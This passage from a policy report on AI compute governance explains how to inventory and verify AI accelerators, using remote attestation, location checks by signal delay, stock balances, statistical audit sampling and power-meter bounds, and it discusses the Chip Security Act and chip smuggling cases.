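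A simple calculation suggests that omissions would rarely change a model's classification. Assume that models are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP, so that there are as many between 10^24 and 10^25 as between 10^25 and 10^26. If every developer left out 1 per cent of its training compute, about one model in 700 would wrongly fall below the EU threshold. If every developer left out 14 per cent, as in the example with the unlisted cluster, about one in 45 would. The real share could be higher, because some developers may plan their training to stay just below the threshold.

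The objection is mostly right for training thresholds. Misjudging utilisation or miscounting which jobs qualify can change the total as much as leaving out a cluster, and a company that never reports omits all of its compute. A developer far from the threshold doesn't need to track down every forgotten machine just to calculate this figure.

The objection is weaker for rules about capacity, because there the total is what the regulator wants to know, and every missing machine lowers the reported total. It fails where the limit is so low that a few servers could make a difference, as in some proposed treaties. A complete list also takes little extra work if the developer already needs one for containment and weight security. The developer can take the accelerators from that list, add a record of what each large job was for, and make the estimate from both.

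## Proving that a listed machine is what the record says

An auditor on a walk-through can read a machine's label but can't see what software it runs, and nobody has time to read 3,000 labels every week. Remote attestation does part of this checking over the network. The machine's hardware signs a statement about its identity and software, and software on the machine can't forge the signature without the hardware's secret key.

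### How a machine signs for itself

Many servers contain a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). A check that uses one has five steps.

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. When the server arrives, the owner enrols it by recording the public key in the inventory.
2. Each time the server starts, every piece of start-up software takes a fingerprint of the next piece before running it. The TPM adds the fingerprint to a running value, which nobody can reset without restarting the server.
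3. The verifier, a program that the owner or an auditor runs elsewhere, sends the server a new random number.
4. The TPM signs the random number together with the running value. It usually signs with a second key, which the verifier has already linked to the first.
5. The verifier checks the signature and the random number, then compares the running value with the approved ones.

The random number prevents a machine from sending an old reply again. The running value follows a simple rule:

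new value = fingerprint of (old value followed by the next piece's fingerprint).

Changing one character in any piece changes the final value, as does loading the pieces in a different order. Nothing checks the first piece, so the method depends on the manufacturer having protected it.

A data-centre GPU works in a similar way. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes the process for the H100. Nvidia fuses keys into the chip during manufacture, and at start-up the GPU checks that its firmware (its built-in software) has a valid signature. When the GPU receives a random number, it signs a report on its firmware and settings, which a protected area of the server's main processor can verify. Nvidia supplies the approved values because customers don't know what the firmware should look like, whereas with a TPM the server's owner decides which operating system to approve.

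Each GPU's reply covers only that GPU, so verifying a server with eight GPUs requires at least nine signed replies, one from each GPU and one from the TPM. The verifier also needs a record of which GPUs belong in which server.

### What the verifier learns

Attestation can confirm some entries in an inventory but not others:

| Entry in the inventory | Does attestation confirm it? |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer and type of chip | Yes, from the certificate |
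| Which individual device it is | Yes, from the key recorded at enrolment |
| Firmware and start-up software | Yes, as of the last start |
| Programs started since then | Usually not |
| Location | Only with a separate location check |
| Network connections | No |
| Owner and purpose | No |

A misclassified machine can pass attestation. The test environment at Irregular had approved software but the wrong network access, so attestation would probably not have revealed the error. A training cluster listed in the inventory as a test system would also pass, because the same chips and firmware can do either job.

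The reply also doesn't prove which physical machine it came from. A dishonest operator could have an unapproved machine pass the random number to an approved one and send back the approved machine's answer. The signature would be genuine, but the reply would describe the approved machine. Someone who visits the rack can rule this out by disconnecting the machine and seeing whether the replies stop.

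### Machines that never enrolled

Attestation checks correctness, not completeness. The verifier contacts only enrolled machines, so one that never enrolled can't fail the check. To see how much the check misses, the organisation needs a count from another source, such as its suppliers' delivery records:

coverage ratio = devices attested ÷ devices delivered.

Suppose the developer in the earlier example owns all its H100s, including the 500 in the unlisted cluster. It checks the 3,000 on its list, and 2,960 of them, or 98.7 per cent, pass. But the invoices show 3,500 deliveries, so the coverage ratio is 2,960 ÷ 3,500, or about 85 per cent. The developer has to explain the other 540 chips: 40 that failed the check or didn't respond, and 500 that nobody checked.

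The developer should match the devices by serial number and not just compare totals. If it had bought 100 of the 2,960 chips second-hand, they wouldn't appear on its invoices, and the true ratio would be 2,860 ÷ 3,500, or about 82 per cent. Chips it has sold or destroyed also lower the ratio, so it should list them separately, with proof of where they went.

A chip registry would make delivery counts more reliable and could help estimate how many chips a country has. It would give each advanced chip an identifier and track it from the factory to its destruction, including resales that don't appear in one company's invoices. Ansari notes that in 2023 fewer than two dozen factories made chips in the advanced categories, so a registry would have few starting points to cover. Keeping track of later owners would be the difficult part.

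Attestation helps somewhat with unlisted machines if the system holding the keys to a model's weights requires it. An unlisted server then can't decrypt the weights, and any request it makes for a key appears in the log.

### Checking location by signal delay

A verifier can limit how far away a chip is by timing its reply. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the random number and measures how long the signed answer takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres a second, so

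greatest possible distance = 300,000 km/s × reply time ÷ 2.

Suppose a company has permission to use a GPU in Singapore, and a landmark there gets a reply in 4 milliseconds. Light travels about 300,000 kilometres per second, so the GPU is at most 300,000 × 0.004 ÷ 2 = 600 kilometres away. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of that speed, so 400 kilometres is more realistic, but the 600-kilometre limit holds even if a cheat uses a faster connection. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. The GPU is therefore not in Hainan or mainland China, though it could be in Malaysia or Indonesia.

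The chip's signing time makes the result less precise. If signing takes 20 milliseconds, the total is 24 milliseconds and the limit grows to 3,600 kilometres, far enough to include southern China. The verifier can subtract the 20 milliseconds only if it knows that the chip can't sign faster.

A quick reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow one may only mean that the network is busy. Several landmarks help narrow down the chip's location, since it has to be within range of all of them. Ansari cites an estimate by the researchers Brass and Aarne that a system with several dozen landmarks would cost less than $1 million over several years.

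The owner could defeat the check by extracting the key from the chip and putting a copy near the landmark. The check also can't show who is using a chip, and a customer in another country may be renting it. It can't replace a walk-through either, because a timing error of a tenth of a millisecond corresponds to 15 kilometres, so the verifier can't tell whether a GPU is in the right room.

Companies can also use location checks on their own machines. Two sources told Reuters that Alphabet, Google's parent company, tracks its own AI chips across its data centres in a similar way to guard against theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

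### How ready the hardware is

In April 2026, Ansari reviewed 20 hardware-level mechanisms for AI governance and rated each as currently deployable, near-term (needs engineering but no basic research), requiring research and development (R&D), or speculative. Ansari based the ratings on published literature, not new tests, and chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed.

| Mechanism | Rating |
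|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Currently deployable |
| Tracing chips through trade data | Currently deployable |
| Chip registry | Near-term |
| Location by signal delay, in software | Near-term |
| Location checks in tamper-resistant hardware | Requires R&D |
| Remote attestation based on existing commercial hardware | Near-term |
| Remote attestation that resists a state with physical access | Requires R&D |
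| On-chip metering | Requires R&D |

On-chip metering means counting operations inside the accelerator. The H100 already has counters for this, but Nvidia built them to find faults, and someone who controls the firmware may be able to change the readings. One proposed design would spread 10,000 small security blocks over the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would take up at most half a per cent of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari doubts that blocks this small would have enough room for protection against physical attacks. Another design would put a separate processor in a sealed enclosure and pass all the chip's data through it, but nobody has published how much this would slow the chip.

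Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. If work had started in April 2026, the meters would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034. Rules that need to work before then have to rely on other methods. Even a perfect meter wouldn't show which operations count under the EU's rules, and it wouldn't help if the chip were missing from every list, because nobody would read it.

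### Nvidia's tracking software

Software for checking location has developed since Ansari's review. Nvidia announced its Fleet Intelligence tool in December 2025, at first for customers to monitor their GPUs. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains that the tool uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are where they should be. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that it is free and can also check the GPUs' integrity cryptographically.

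On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use the tool. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the records feed into audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. Nvidia will also continue to visit customers' sites after delivery.

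Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, about as many H100s as a single cluster would have needed to reach the old American reporting threshold. The new requirement will raise that number, but it doesn't apply to American cloud companies or to firms that own GPUs for their own use. A neocloud could also install the tool on 900 of its 1,000 GPUs and sell the other 100. Nvidia could detect this by comparing the tool's records with delivery records. If it published the share of delivered GPUs that the tool covers, outsiders would learn more than they do from the total of 100,000.

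Nvidia can put commercial pressure on companies that refuse monitoring. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports a claim that cloud providers there must join its monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. That should work on a company that wants to keep buying from Nvidia, but a smuggler making a single shipment has little to lose.

### The Chip Security Act

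Congress may soon turn some of this into law. The Chip Security Act, a bill from May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require a way to verify whether exported AI chips have ended up in forbidden countries. The version a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the department up to a year to impose this requirement, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026).

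The bill doesn't require a hardware method. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three ways to comply: inspections, attestations by companies, and location signals from the chips. An attestation here is a company's own statement, so it has the same weakness as a self-reported compute figure. Rehman's main criticism is that the inspections in the bill are "periodic". An owner who knows the date can move chips in or out beforehand, so inspections need to be random or at very short notice. The Commerce Department would choose the method, and the strength of the law would depend on that choice.

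In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and physicist who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do it, though they never put this in writing. Reuters had reported in May 2025 that independent experts agreed with Foster that much of the technology was already in Nvidia's chips. Nvidia now requires its own tool, which suggests that basic location checks are feasible but doesn't show how well they resist cheating.

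Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip bills on 3 December 2026 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The Act was not yet law on 5 December. It covers chips that leave the United States, so it wouldn't help an American company find a forgotten GPU in its own building.

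### Machines too old to attest

Many older machines lack the hardware for attestation. On servers from around 2017, such as those in the earlier comparison with H100s, the TPM was often an optional extra, though an engineer can sometimes add one later. Nvidia introduced full attestation for its data-centre GPUs with the H100 in 2022, and the A100 and earlier GPUs generally can't produce an equivalent report. These chips still matter because one A100 with enough ordinary memory can run a model of 671 billion weights. For accelerators from other manufacturers, the owner has to check whether each product supports attestation.

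An owner has several options for machines like these:

| Option | What it offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate meter or network tap | An independent record of power use or traffic | Doesn't directly identify the software |
| Numbered seal on the case | Evidence that someone has opened it | Doesn't reveal changes over the network |
| Network isolation | Less harm if the record is wrong | Someone has to test that it is real |
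| Retirement | No need for further checks after the owner wipes or destroys the disks | The cost of a replacement |

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider external devices the best way to make some existing chips verifiable, because engineers could fit them without changing the chip. But many of these devices don't exist yet or haven't been rigorously tested, and the strongest network taps would need new hardware around the chip. Chips with weak built-in security may need replacing if an agreement relies on what they report about themselves.

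For most organisations, retiring an old server that has no accelerators is the simplest choice, since its computing power is worth little, but an A100 may be worth keeping. It is reasonable to combine a seal, which protects against someone opening the case, with an isolated network, which protects against changes from outside. Someone still has to visit the machine to check the seal and the software.

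### Privacy, trust, cost and flaws

Regular reports from every GPU could show a manufacturer or a government where a company's machines are and how busy they are. An identity check needs much less data, and a company can run its own verifier and give outsiders only the results. But an auditor who sees less has to accept more without checking it, and Ansari considers perfect privacy and perfect verification incompatible. This tradeoff hardly matters when a company checks its own inventory, because the data can stay inside the company.

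Customers may also worry that tracking would give someone else control of their chips. Nvidia has said it wants no backdoors, kill switches or spyware. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page in favour of the bill, says the bill forbids all three. But the wording it cites says only that nobody may interpret the bill as requiring them, which seems weaker than a ban. CAIS Action Fund also notes that the bill allows periodic on-site audits, so machines with no outside connection could stay offline. Attestation doesn't need a way to switch off a chip. But Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU.

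Trust in the manufacturer is harder to replace. Nvidia sells the chips, issues their keys, publishes the approved firmware values and runs the tracking service, and it earns money from sales that stricter checks might prevent. Fleet Intelligence is open source, so outsiders can read its code, but this doesn't let them inspect the keys or the firmware. A foreign government might not trust an American company at all. Independent delivery records and surprise visits reduce the problem. For a treaty between rivals, Baker and colleagues suggest separate devices that both sides have examined.

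The direct cost is small. If the $1 million estimate for landmarks is right and the system covers 100,000 GPUs, the landmarks cost $10 per GPU, compared with up to $40,000 for the GPU itself. Staff time probably costs more, because every firmware update changes the approved values and someone has to investigate each machine that no longer matches. Export checks also take time. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the server company International Computer Concepts, told Martin that the new American rules were "another hurdle" for honest customers in Malaysia, but that the company would use Fleet Intelligence if it helped them get approval.

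A flaw in the hardware or firmware can undermine the signature. Attestation shows which firmware a machine started with, not whether that firmware is safe. Researchers have repeatedly broken Intel's SGX, an older technology that creates protected areas in processors. Someone who steals a signing key can also forge replies. A flaw in the silicon may have no complete fix, but a manufacturer can often fix firmware and cancel stolen keys. Attestation then helps find the machines that still run the old firmware.

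The owner of a hidden or misdescribed chip can also attack it physically. Ansari quotes RAND's finding that the H100's protections "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". But opening and altering thousands of chips one at a time would be impractical, even for a state. Ansari therefore argues that the hardware can be breakable, as long as breaking it costs commercial cheats more than complying and leaves traces that an inspector can find. A company that has only lost track of its machines needs less protection, since nobody there is trying to forge a reply. It can start with the attestation features that its newer servers and GPUs already have.

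## Auditing for machines missing from the list

An auditor who doubts a list of machines can use purchase records, bills, network scans and floor plans to work out how many machines there should be, estimate how many are not on any list, and choose where to check.

### Balancing purchases against machines

Nuclear inspectors start with bookkeeping. They take the stock at the beginning of a period, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with what is physically there. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted for* gives the equation:

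material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock.

The same sum works for accelerators. Suppose a company started with none and has since bought 10,000 H100s:

| Entry | Accelerators |
|---|---|
| Bought | 10,000 |
| Returned to the supplier | 180 |
| Destroyed, with proof | 60 |
| Should be on site | 9,760 |
| Counted in racks | 9,400 |
| Counted as spares | 310 |
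| Unaccounted for | 50 |

The 50 missing H100s are only half a per cent of the purchases, but at sixteen chips per copy they could run three copies of a trillion-parameter model such as Kimi K2. They would be far less useful for training, since they would need about 16 years to reach 10^25 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation.

The IAEA expects some difference at plants that process powders or liquids, because measurements are never exact, and it uses statistics to judge whether measurement error could explain the difference. At a plutonium reprocessing plant the expected uncertainty is 1 per cent, so a difference of half a per cent would be unremarkable. At a site that holds separate, countable items, the difference should be zero, and any other result calls for an investigation. Accelerators are countable items with serial numbers, so the company can't attribute the missing 50 to measurement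 error.

A gap can have causes other than theft. The 50 chips could be in an unopened box or on loan to a partner, or someone may have entered an invoice twice. The auditor can compare the serial numbers on the delivery notes with those on site to find out which 50 are missing, and then ask who last had them.

A balance of zero doesn't prove that no chips are missing, either. The IAEA warns that someone can hide a loss by recording it as waste or another legitimate removal if nobody verifies the entry. The company in the example could close its gap by adding 50 to the "destroyed" line. The auditor should therefore ask for proof of each destruction and get the supplier to confirm the 180 returns. If the supplier received only 150, the number of missing chips rises to 80.

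An auditor can roughly check the number of removals against normal failure rates. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. At that rate, a fleet of 10,000 would lose about 45 a year and take more than five years to reach 240 removals. If the company bought its chips two years ago and has already removed 240, the auditor should ask why. There may be a good reason, such as a faulty batch, and one centre's failure rate may not apply elsewhere.

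The closing stock has to come from a physical count. If the company copies the 9,400 from its inventory, the auditor is only comparing one record with another, and a chip that left the building without anyone updating the inventory will still appear to be there.

Next year's balance starts from the 9,710 chips the auditor counted, so it no longer includes the missing 50. A company that lost 50 chips every year would report the same small gap each time, even after it had lost 200. The IAEA also adds up the differences over several periods, which would reveal the growing loss. An even better method for accelerators is to keep the missing serial numbers on an open list until someone finds the chips.

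The entry for purchases is the hardest to verify, because a research team may have bought chips from its own budget. Suppliers' records can fill some of the gaps, but Avellar and Grunewald note that many chips pass through server builders, distributors and a large, scattered network of resellers. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has export filings that show quantities and customers, but they record past shipments and don't show what a customer has now. BIS requires inventory logs only from certain approved foreign data centres, which also report twice a year.

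A chip registry would provide most of the entries in the balance, but *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out that older, unregistered chips would remain outside the system.

This method suits chips better than other things AI developers use. Baker and colleagues explain that AI chips are specialised and take up a lot of space, whereas datasets and algorithms take up very little. Chips also can't be copied, so their number changes only when some arrive or leave. A balance wouldn't work for model weights, because someone can make a new copy without any delivery.

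### Comparing two lists

A balance needs good purchase records. Without them, an auditor can use two incomplete lists to estimate how many machines are missing, if the lists were made independently. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and then check how many fish in the next catch have marks.

Suppose a network scan finds 9,000 machines, the company's internal billing system charges departments for 8,500, and 8,100 appear in both. The scan therefore found 8,100 of the 8,500 billed machines, or 95.3 per cent. If it was equally good at finding unbilled machines, its 9,000 are also 95.3 per cent of the total:

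estimated total = 9,000 × 8,500 ÷ 8,100 ≈ 9,444.

The two lists together contain 9,000 + 8,500 − 8,100 = 9,400 different machines, so about 44 are on neither. If the assumptions hold, this estimate would be within about 14 of the true number 95 per cent of the time.

That precision is misleading, because the assumptions rarely hold for forgotten machines. When a project ends, its department may stop paying for its servers, and the network team may stop scanning the part of the network they are on. A machine missing from one list is then more likely to be missing from the other. The following hypothetical company has exactly the same two lists, but 600 of its machines are forgotten ones with only a 20 per cent chance of appearing on each:

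| Machines | Total | In the scan | In billing | In both | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well kept | 9,214 | 8,880 | 8,380 | 8,076 | 30 |
| Forgotten | 600 | 120 | 120 | 24 | 384 |
| All | 9,814 | 9,000 | 8,500 | 8,100 | 414 |

The auditor sees only the 9,000, 8,500 and 8,100 in the bottom row, so they would still estimate 44 missing machines when the true number is 414. For neglected machines, the estimate is best treated as a minimum.

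The method can also overestimate the total. If the lists use different names for the same machine, the auditor may count it as two. Failing to match just 81 of the 8,100 shared machines would raise the estimated total from 9,444 to about 9,540. The lists also have to cover the same kind of machine. A scan of the office network and a bill for cloud servers would share almost no machines, so the method would estimate a huge number of missing machines that don't exist.

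A physical search can test the estimate. If the auditor searches a random tenth of the rooms and finds 30 machines that are on neither list, there are probably about 300 in the whole company, and the estimate of 44 is far too low. It also helps to divide the machines into groups, for example by age or department, and estimate each group separately, because machines within a group are more alike.

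The 1,300 machines that appear on only one list need attention whatever the estimate is. Nobody is paying for 900 of them, and the scan couldn't find the other 400. Somebody can follow up each of these machines, but can't tell from the estimate of 44 where to look.

### How many places to check

Checking every rack and cupboard may be too expensive, so auditors often check a random sample. To find unlisted machines, they have to draw the sample from a floor plan or a list of network sockets, not from the inventory.

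Suppose 1 per cent of locations have a fault, such as an unlisted server. A random check has a 99 per cent chance of missing all of these locations, and 299 checks in a row have a chance of 0.99^299, or just under 5 per cent. The auditor therefore needs 299 checks for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one fault. Rarer faults take many more:

| Share of locations with a fault | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
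|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If none of the 299 checks finds a fault, the auditor can be fairly confident that fewer than 1 per cent of locations have one. In a company with 20,000 locations, almost 200 could still be faulty.

The size of the site makes little difference unless the site is small. The IAEA uses this formula:

checks = N × (1 − m^(1/D)), rounded up,

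where N is the number of items, m is the acceptable chance of missing every fault, and D is the number of faulty items. With m at 5 per cent and faults in 1 per cent of the items, 10,000 items need 296 checks and 1,000 items need 259.

The IAEA starts by deciding what amount of material would matter and calculating how many items someone would have to take to get it, rather than by assuming a percentage of faults. For AI hardware, the number of checks depends heavily on the amount chosen. The 9,400 accelerators in racks would fill 1,175 eight-chip servers. If the auditor is worried about the loss of 1,000 H100s, 125 servers would have to be missing or fake, and 28 random checks would give a 95 per cent chance of finding one. If the worry is that someone could run a single copy of a trillion-parameter model, two servers would be enough, and the auditor would have to check 913 for the same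 chance, so it is simpler to check them all.

Targeted checks work better than random ones when the auditor has reason to suspect certain places. Suppose half of all faults are in a tenth of the locations, such as old laboratories and the offices of companies the firm has bought. If the overall fault rate is 1 per cent, the rate in those places is 5 per cent, and 59 checks there are about as likely to find a fault as 299 random checks across all locations. Rooms that use more power than their listed machines can explain are also good targets.

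However, a targeted sample can't be used to estimate the company's overall fault rate, and someone who wants to hide a machine may guess which places the auditor will visit. It therefore makes sense to target most checks at suspicious places and choose the rest at random. Avellar and Grunewald similarly recommend saving on-site inspections for high-risk exports, because they take so much work.

They also describe a cheaper random check, in which the owner has to send a particular chip to a nearby US embassy or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. This saves the inspectors a journey, and the short deadline makes it hard to fetch a chip from another country. The embassy would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a fake, though. The method covers only chips with known serial numbers, so it can't find unlisted ones.

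### Fake servers in a warehouse

All these sample sizes assume that the auditor recognises every fault they see. That is reasonable for neglected machines, which nobody has disguised. But if someone has prepared for the visit so that half of the faults would pass inspection, the auditor needs 598 checks instead of 299.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of AI servers in 2024 and 2025, many of which went on to China without an export licence. Prosecutors allege that the defendants put thousands of non-working replicas where the real servers should have been. They allegedly showed some to the manufacturer's auditors in August 2025 and later prepared some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection, with serial-number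 stickers moved from one box to another.

The manufacturer was Super Micro. One defendant, a contractor, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026 (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Super Micro's co-founder denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026).

An auditor who only counted boxes and read stickers would have found the right number of servers. The 310 spares in the earlier balance would be the easiest to fake, because nobody expects a spare to be running. Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking serial numbers first, then switching on some of the machines and confirming their chips by attestation. They also want inspectors to verify who is showing them around. In the Super Micro case, one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

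Employees may know things that inspecting the equipment can't reveal. Baker and colleagues list the people who would probably know about a large undeclared site, including builders, maintenance and security staff, suppliers, and finance and legal staff. Talking to them takes little effort and is especially useful when machines were left out through neglect, because nobody then has much reason to lie. If managers are hiding something, it works only if somebody involved is willing to talk.

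### What a power meter can rule out

An auditor who finds every machine may still not know whether some did undeclared work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre records what its chips did and shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden training run. This is the same kind of balance as before, applied to computing time instead of chips.

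A meter on the power supply looks like a good independent check on those records, because every calculation uses energy and the meter doesn't rely on the owner's software. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much such a meter can prove, assuming the owner can't tamper with it, the declared work ran, and the owner is trying to hide additional work.

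The energy needed for one operation varies with the work, so the same meter reading is consistent with different amounts of computation. The researchers' bound is the largest amount of hidden computation consistent with the reading, divided by the most the machine could do in the same period in the number format of the declared work. A bound of zero would rule out hidden work, while a bound of 1 means that the reading is consistent with as much hidden work as the machine could do at full speed throughout the period.

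They measured the necessary quantities on Nvidia A100s. Each row below keeps the conditions of the rows above it:

| What the auditor knows or assumes | Largest hidden share the meter can't exclude |
|---|---|
| The meter reading and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| What the declared work costs in energy, from running it again under the same conditions | 0.34 |
| Any hidden work resembles two language-model calculations that the researchers measured | 0.071 |
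| Background power use is that of a machine already at work | 0.059 |

Over 30 days, a bound of 1.16 equals about 35 days of full-speed work, and a bound of 0.059 equals less than two days. The worst case can exceed 1 because a chip may perform more operations per second in a number format other than the declared one.

The 1.16 is a cautious upper limit that an owner may not be able to reach in practice. But Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 0.41 of the machine's capacity in a test designed to defeat the meter. The true worst case with only a meter and a check on the number format is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16, which is too much for any serious limit on computing.

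The stricter figures are more encouraging, but nobody can rely on them yet. The auditor must know the chip's clock speed to rerun the declared work under the same conditions, and no ready method can establish that speed without trusting the owner. Without a verified clock speed, the bound stays at about 1. The researchers also tested only one GPU model, took readings from a counter on the chip instead of an external meter, and have no bound for a whole data centre.

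Even a bound of 0.059 might be too loose for a large site. The 9,400 H100s in the earlier example could do about 2.9 × 10^26 operations in a year at full speed. If the same bound applied to them, the meter could miss up to 1.7 × 10^25 operations, which is more than the EU's threshold for a single training run.

Baker and colleagues had proposed power meters and similar sensors as one of six layers of verification for AI agreements. The new results suggest that this layer needs support from other measurements. Power readings can still help find a forgotten server, because nobody is disguising its power use.

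### Choosing the auditor

The cost of an audit is mostly staff time. If it takes two minutes to scan the label on each of 1,175 servers, ten minutes to do each of 299 spot checks, and 15 minutes to explain each of the 1,300 machines found on only one list, the audit would take about 410 hours, or ten weeks for one person. Most of that time would go to explaining the differences between the lists. The work would cost about $41,000 if done by the company's own staff at an assumed $100 an hour, or about $124,000 if done by outside specialists at $300 an hour. By comparison, the 10,000 accelerators cost up to $400 million, at up to $40,000 each.

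| Auditor | Access now | Main weakness | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Buildings, networks, invoices and staff | Reports to the managers it is checking | Lowest |
| Financial auditor | Invoices, contracts and some physical checks | Looks for errors in money, not in computing capacity | Moderate if added to the yearly audit |
| Embedded evaluator | Whatever the developer agrees to, usually models and safety systems | May have no right to see purchases or buildings | High, because few people have the skills |
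| Regulator | Official filings and whatever the law lets it inspect | Too few staff for regular visits | High, and paid by the public |

An internal team is the best choice for finding neglected machines. It already has most of the access it needs, and the company benefits when those machines are found. But the team may overlook the same machines as the people who made the list, and it can't do much if senior managers want to hide something. In the Super Micro case, one of the manufacturer's executives is among those accused of deceiving its compliance team.

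Financial auditors already compare purchases with equipment, so they could add a chip balance to their work fairly easily. However, they concentrate on errors large enough to mislead investors. The 50 missing accelerators are worth up to $2 million, which may be too little to matter in the accounts of a large developer. An old A100 may have no value in the accounts but still be able to help run a large model. A company would have to ask its auditor to count the chips, not just check their value.

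An embedded evaluator works temporarily inside the developer and may understand its computing better than the other auditors do. But evaluators have mostly studied models and the systems that monitor them, as METR did at OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry group of AI developers, excluded broader auditing and checks on regulatory compliance from its report on outside assessments. An evaluator would need a new agreement that gives access to delivery records, bills and server rooms.

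*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits to continuous checks that can withstand deception. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) compares current outside evaluations to the lowest level, which involves some testing but limited access. The highest level includes short-notice building inspections and hardware tests. According to the proposal, as quoted by Ansari, the highest levels are "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". But inspectors can already visit a building, read serial numbers and
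check the number of chips against invoices.

Unlike the others, a regulator can have the power to demand records from an unwilling company, but staffing limits how much it can audit. Avellar and Grunewald think that even the $450 million the Trump administration requested for BIS in fiscal year 2027 wouldn't fully close its resource gap. They propose letting BIS accredit private auditors to do some of the work, but no such system exists yet. Auditors could also direct staff around a building by live video, which is cheaper than travelling there. They would have to ask for unpredictable actions, such as opening a particular rack, because AI can now generate convincing fake video.

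An internal audit once a year is probably enough for a company that mainly wants to find its own forgotten machines. If a regulator or a partner has to rely on the result, an outsider should control the parts that are easiest to manipulate. The supplier can send its delivery records straight to the outsider, who also chooses the random locations and announces them only on the day. The company's staff can still do most of the counting, which keeps the cost down.

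## Finding undeclared AI chips across a country

A company looking for its own missing chips has invoices, keys and staff. A government trying to find all the large AI hardware in its country starts without these, and a treaty body also has to check what governments tell it. Governments and treaty bodies can both begin with outside sources such as chip sales records, satellite images and electricity records.

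### How many chips there are and who owns them

Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch AI's data to work out how much the public record shows about the world's AI chips:

| Group | Chips | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| All frontier AI chips | 20.2 million | 100% |
| Traced to a named company | 15.7 million | 78% |
| Attributed to China as a whole | 1.12 million | 6% |
| Other owners | 3.36 million | 17% |
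| In an identified facility, whoever owns them | about 3 million | 15% |

In January 2026 Epoch AI's total was more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The two totals aren't directly comparable, because one chip can count as several H100-equivalents. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 in Epoch AI's total. Sales have continued, so the stock in December 2026 is probably larger than either total.

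Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* relies on company disclosures and analysts' estimates, so a small cloud company that publishes nothing may end up under "other" even if it isn't hiding anything. Koopmanschap and Barten think many of the untraced chips could be traced with more work, which would leave around a million unaccounted for.

The share of chips in identified facilities is low partly because Epoch AI looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources. More than 12 million chips have a known owner but no publicly identified building, and owners such as Google and Microsoft presumably know where theirs are. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle) own about two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. A government could learn the location of most chips by asking a few large firms.

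Even when a chip's owner is listed, that owner may no longer have the chip. Epoch AI doesn't explicitly model the number of chips smuggled into China, so some smuggled chips may appear under the company that first bought them. The owner may also not be the user, since most leading AI developers rent their chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents a separate dataset on how much computing capacity five of the top developers use.

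### What satellites can see

Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, so a large AI site needs conspicuous cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten compared three sizes of site:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
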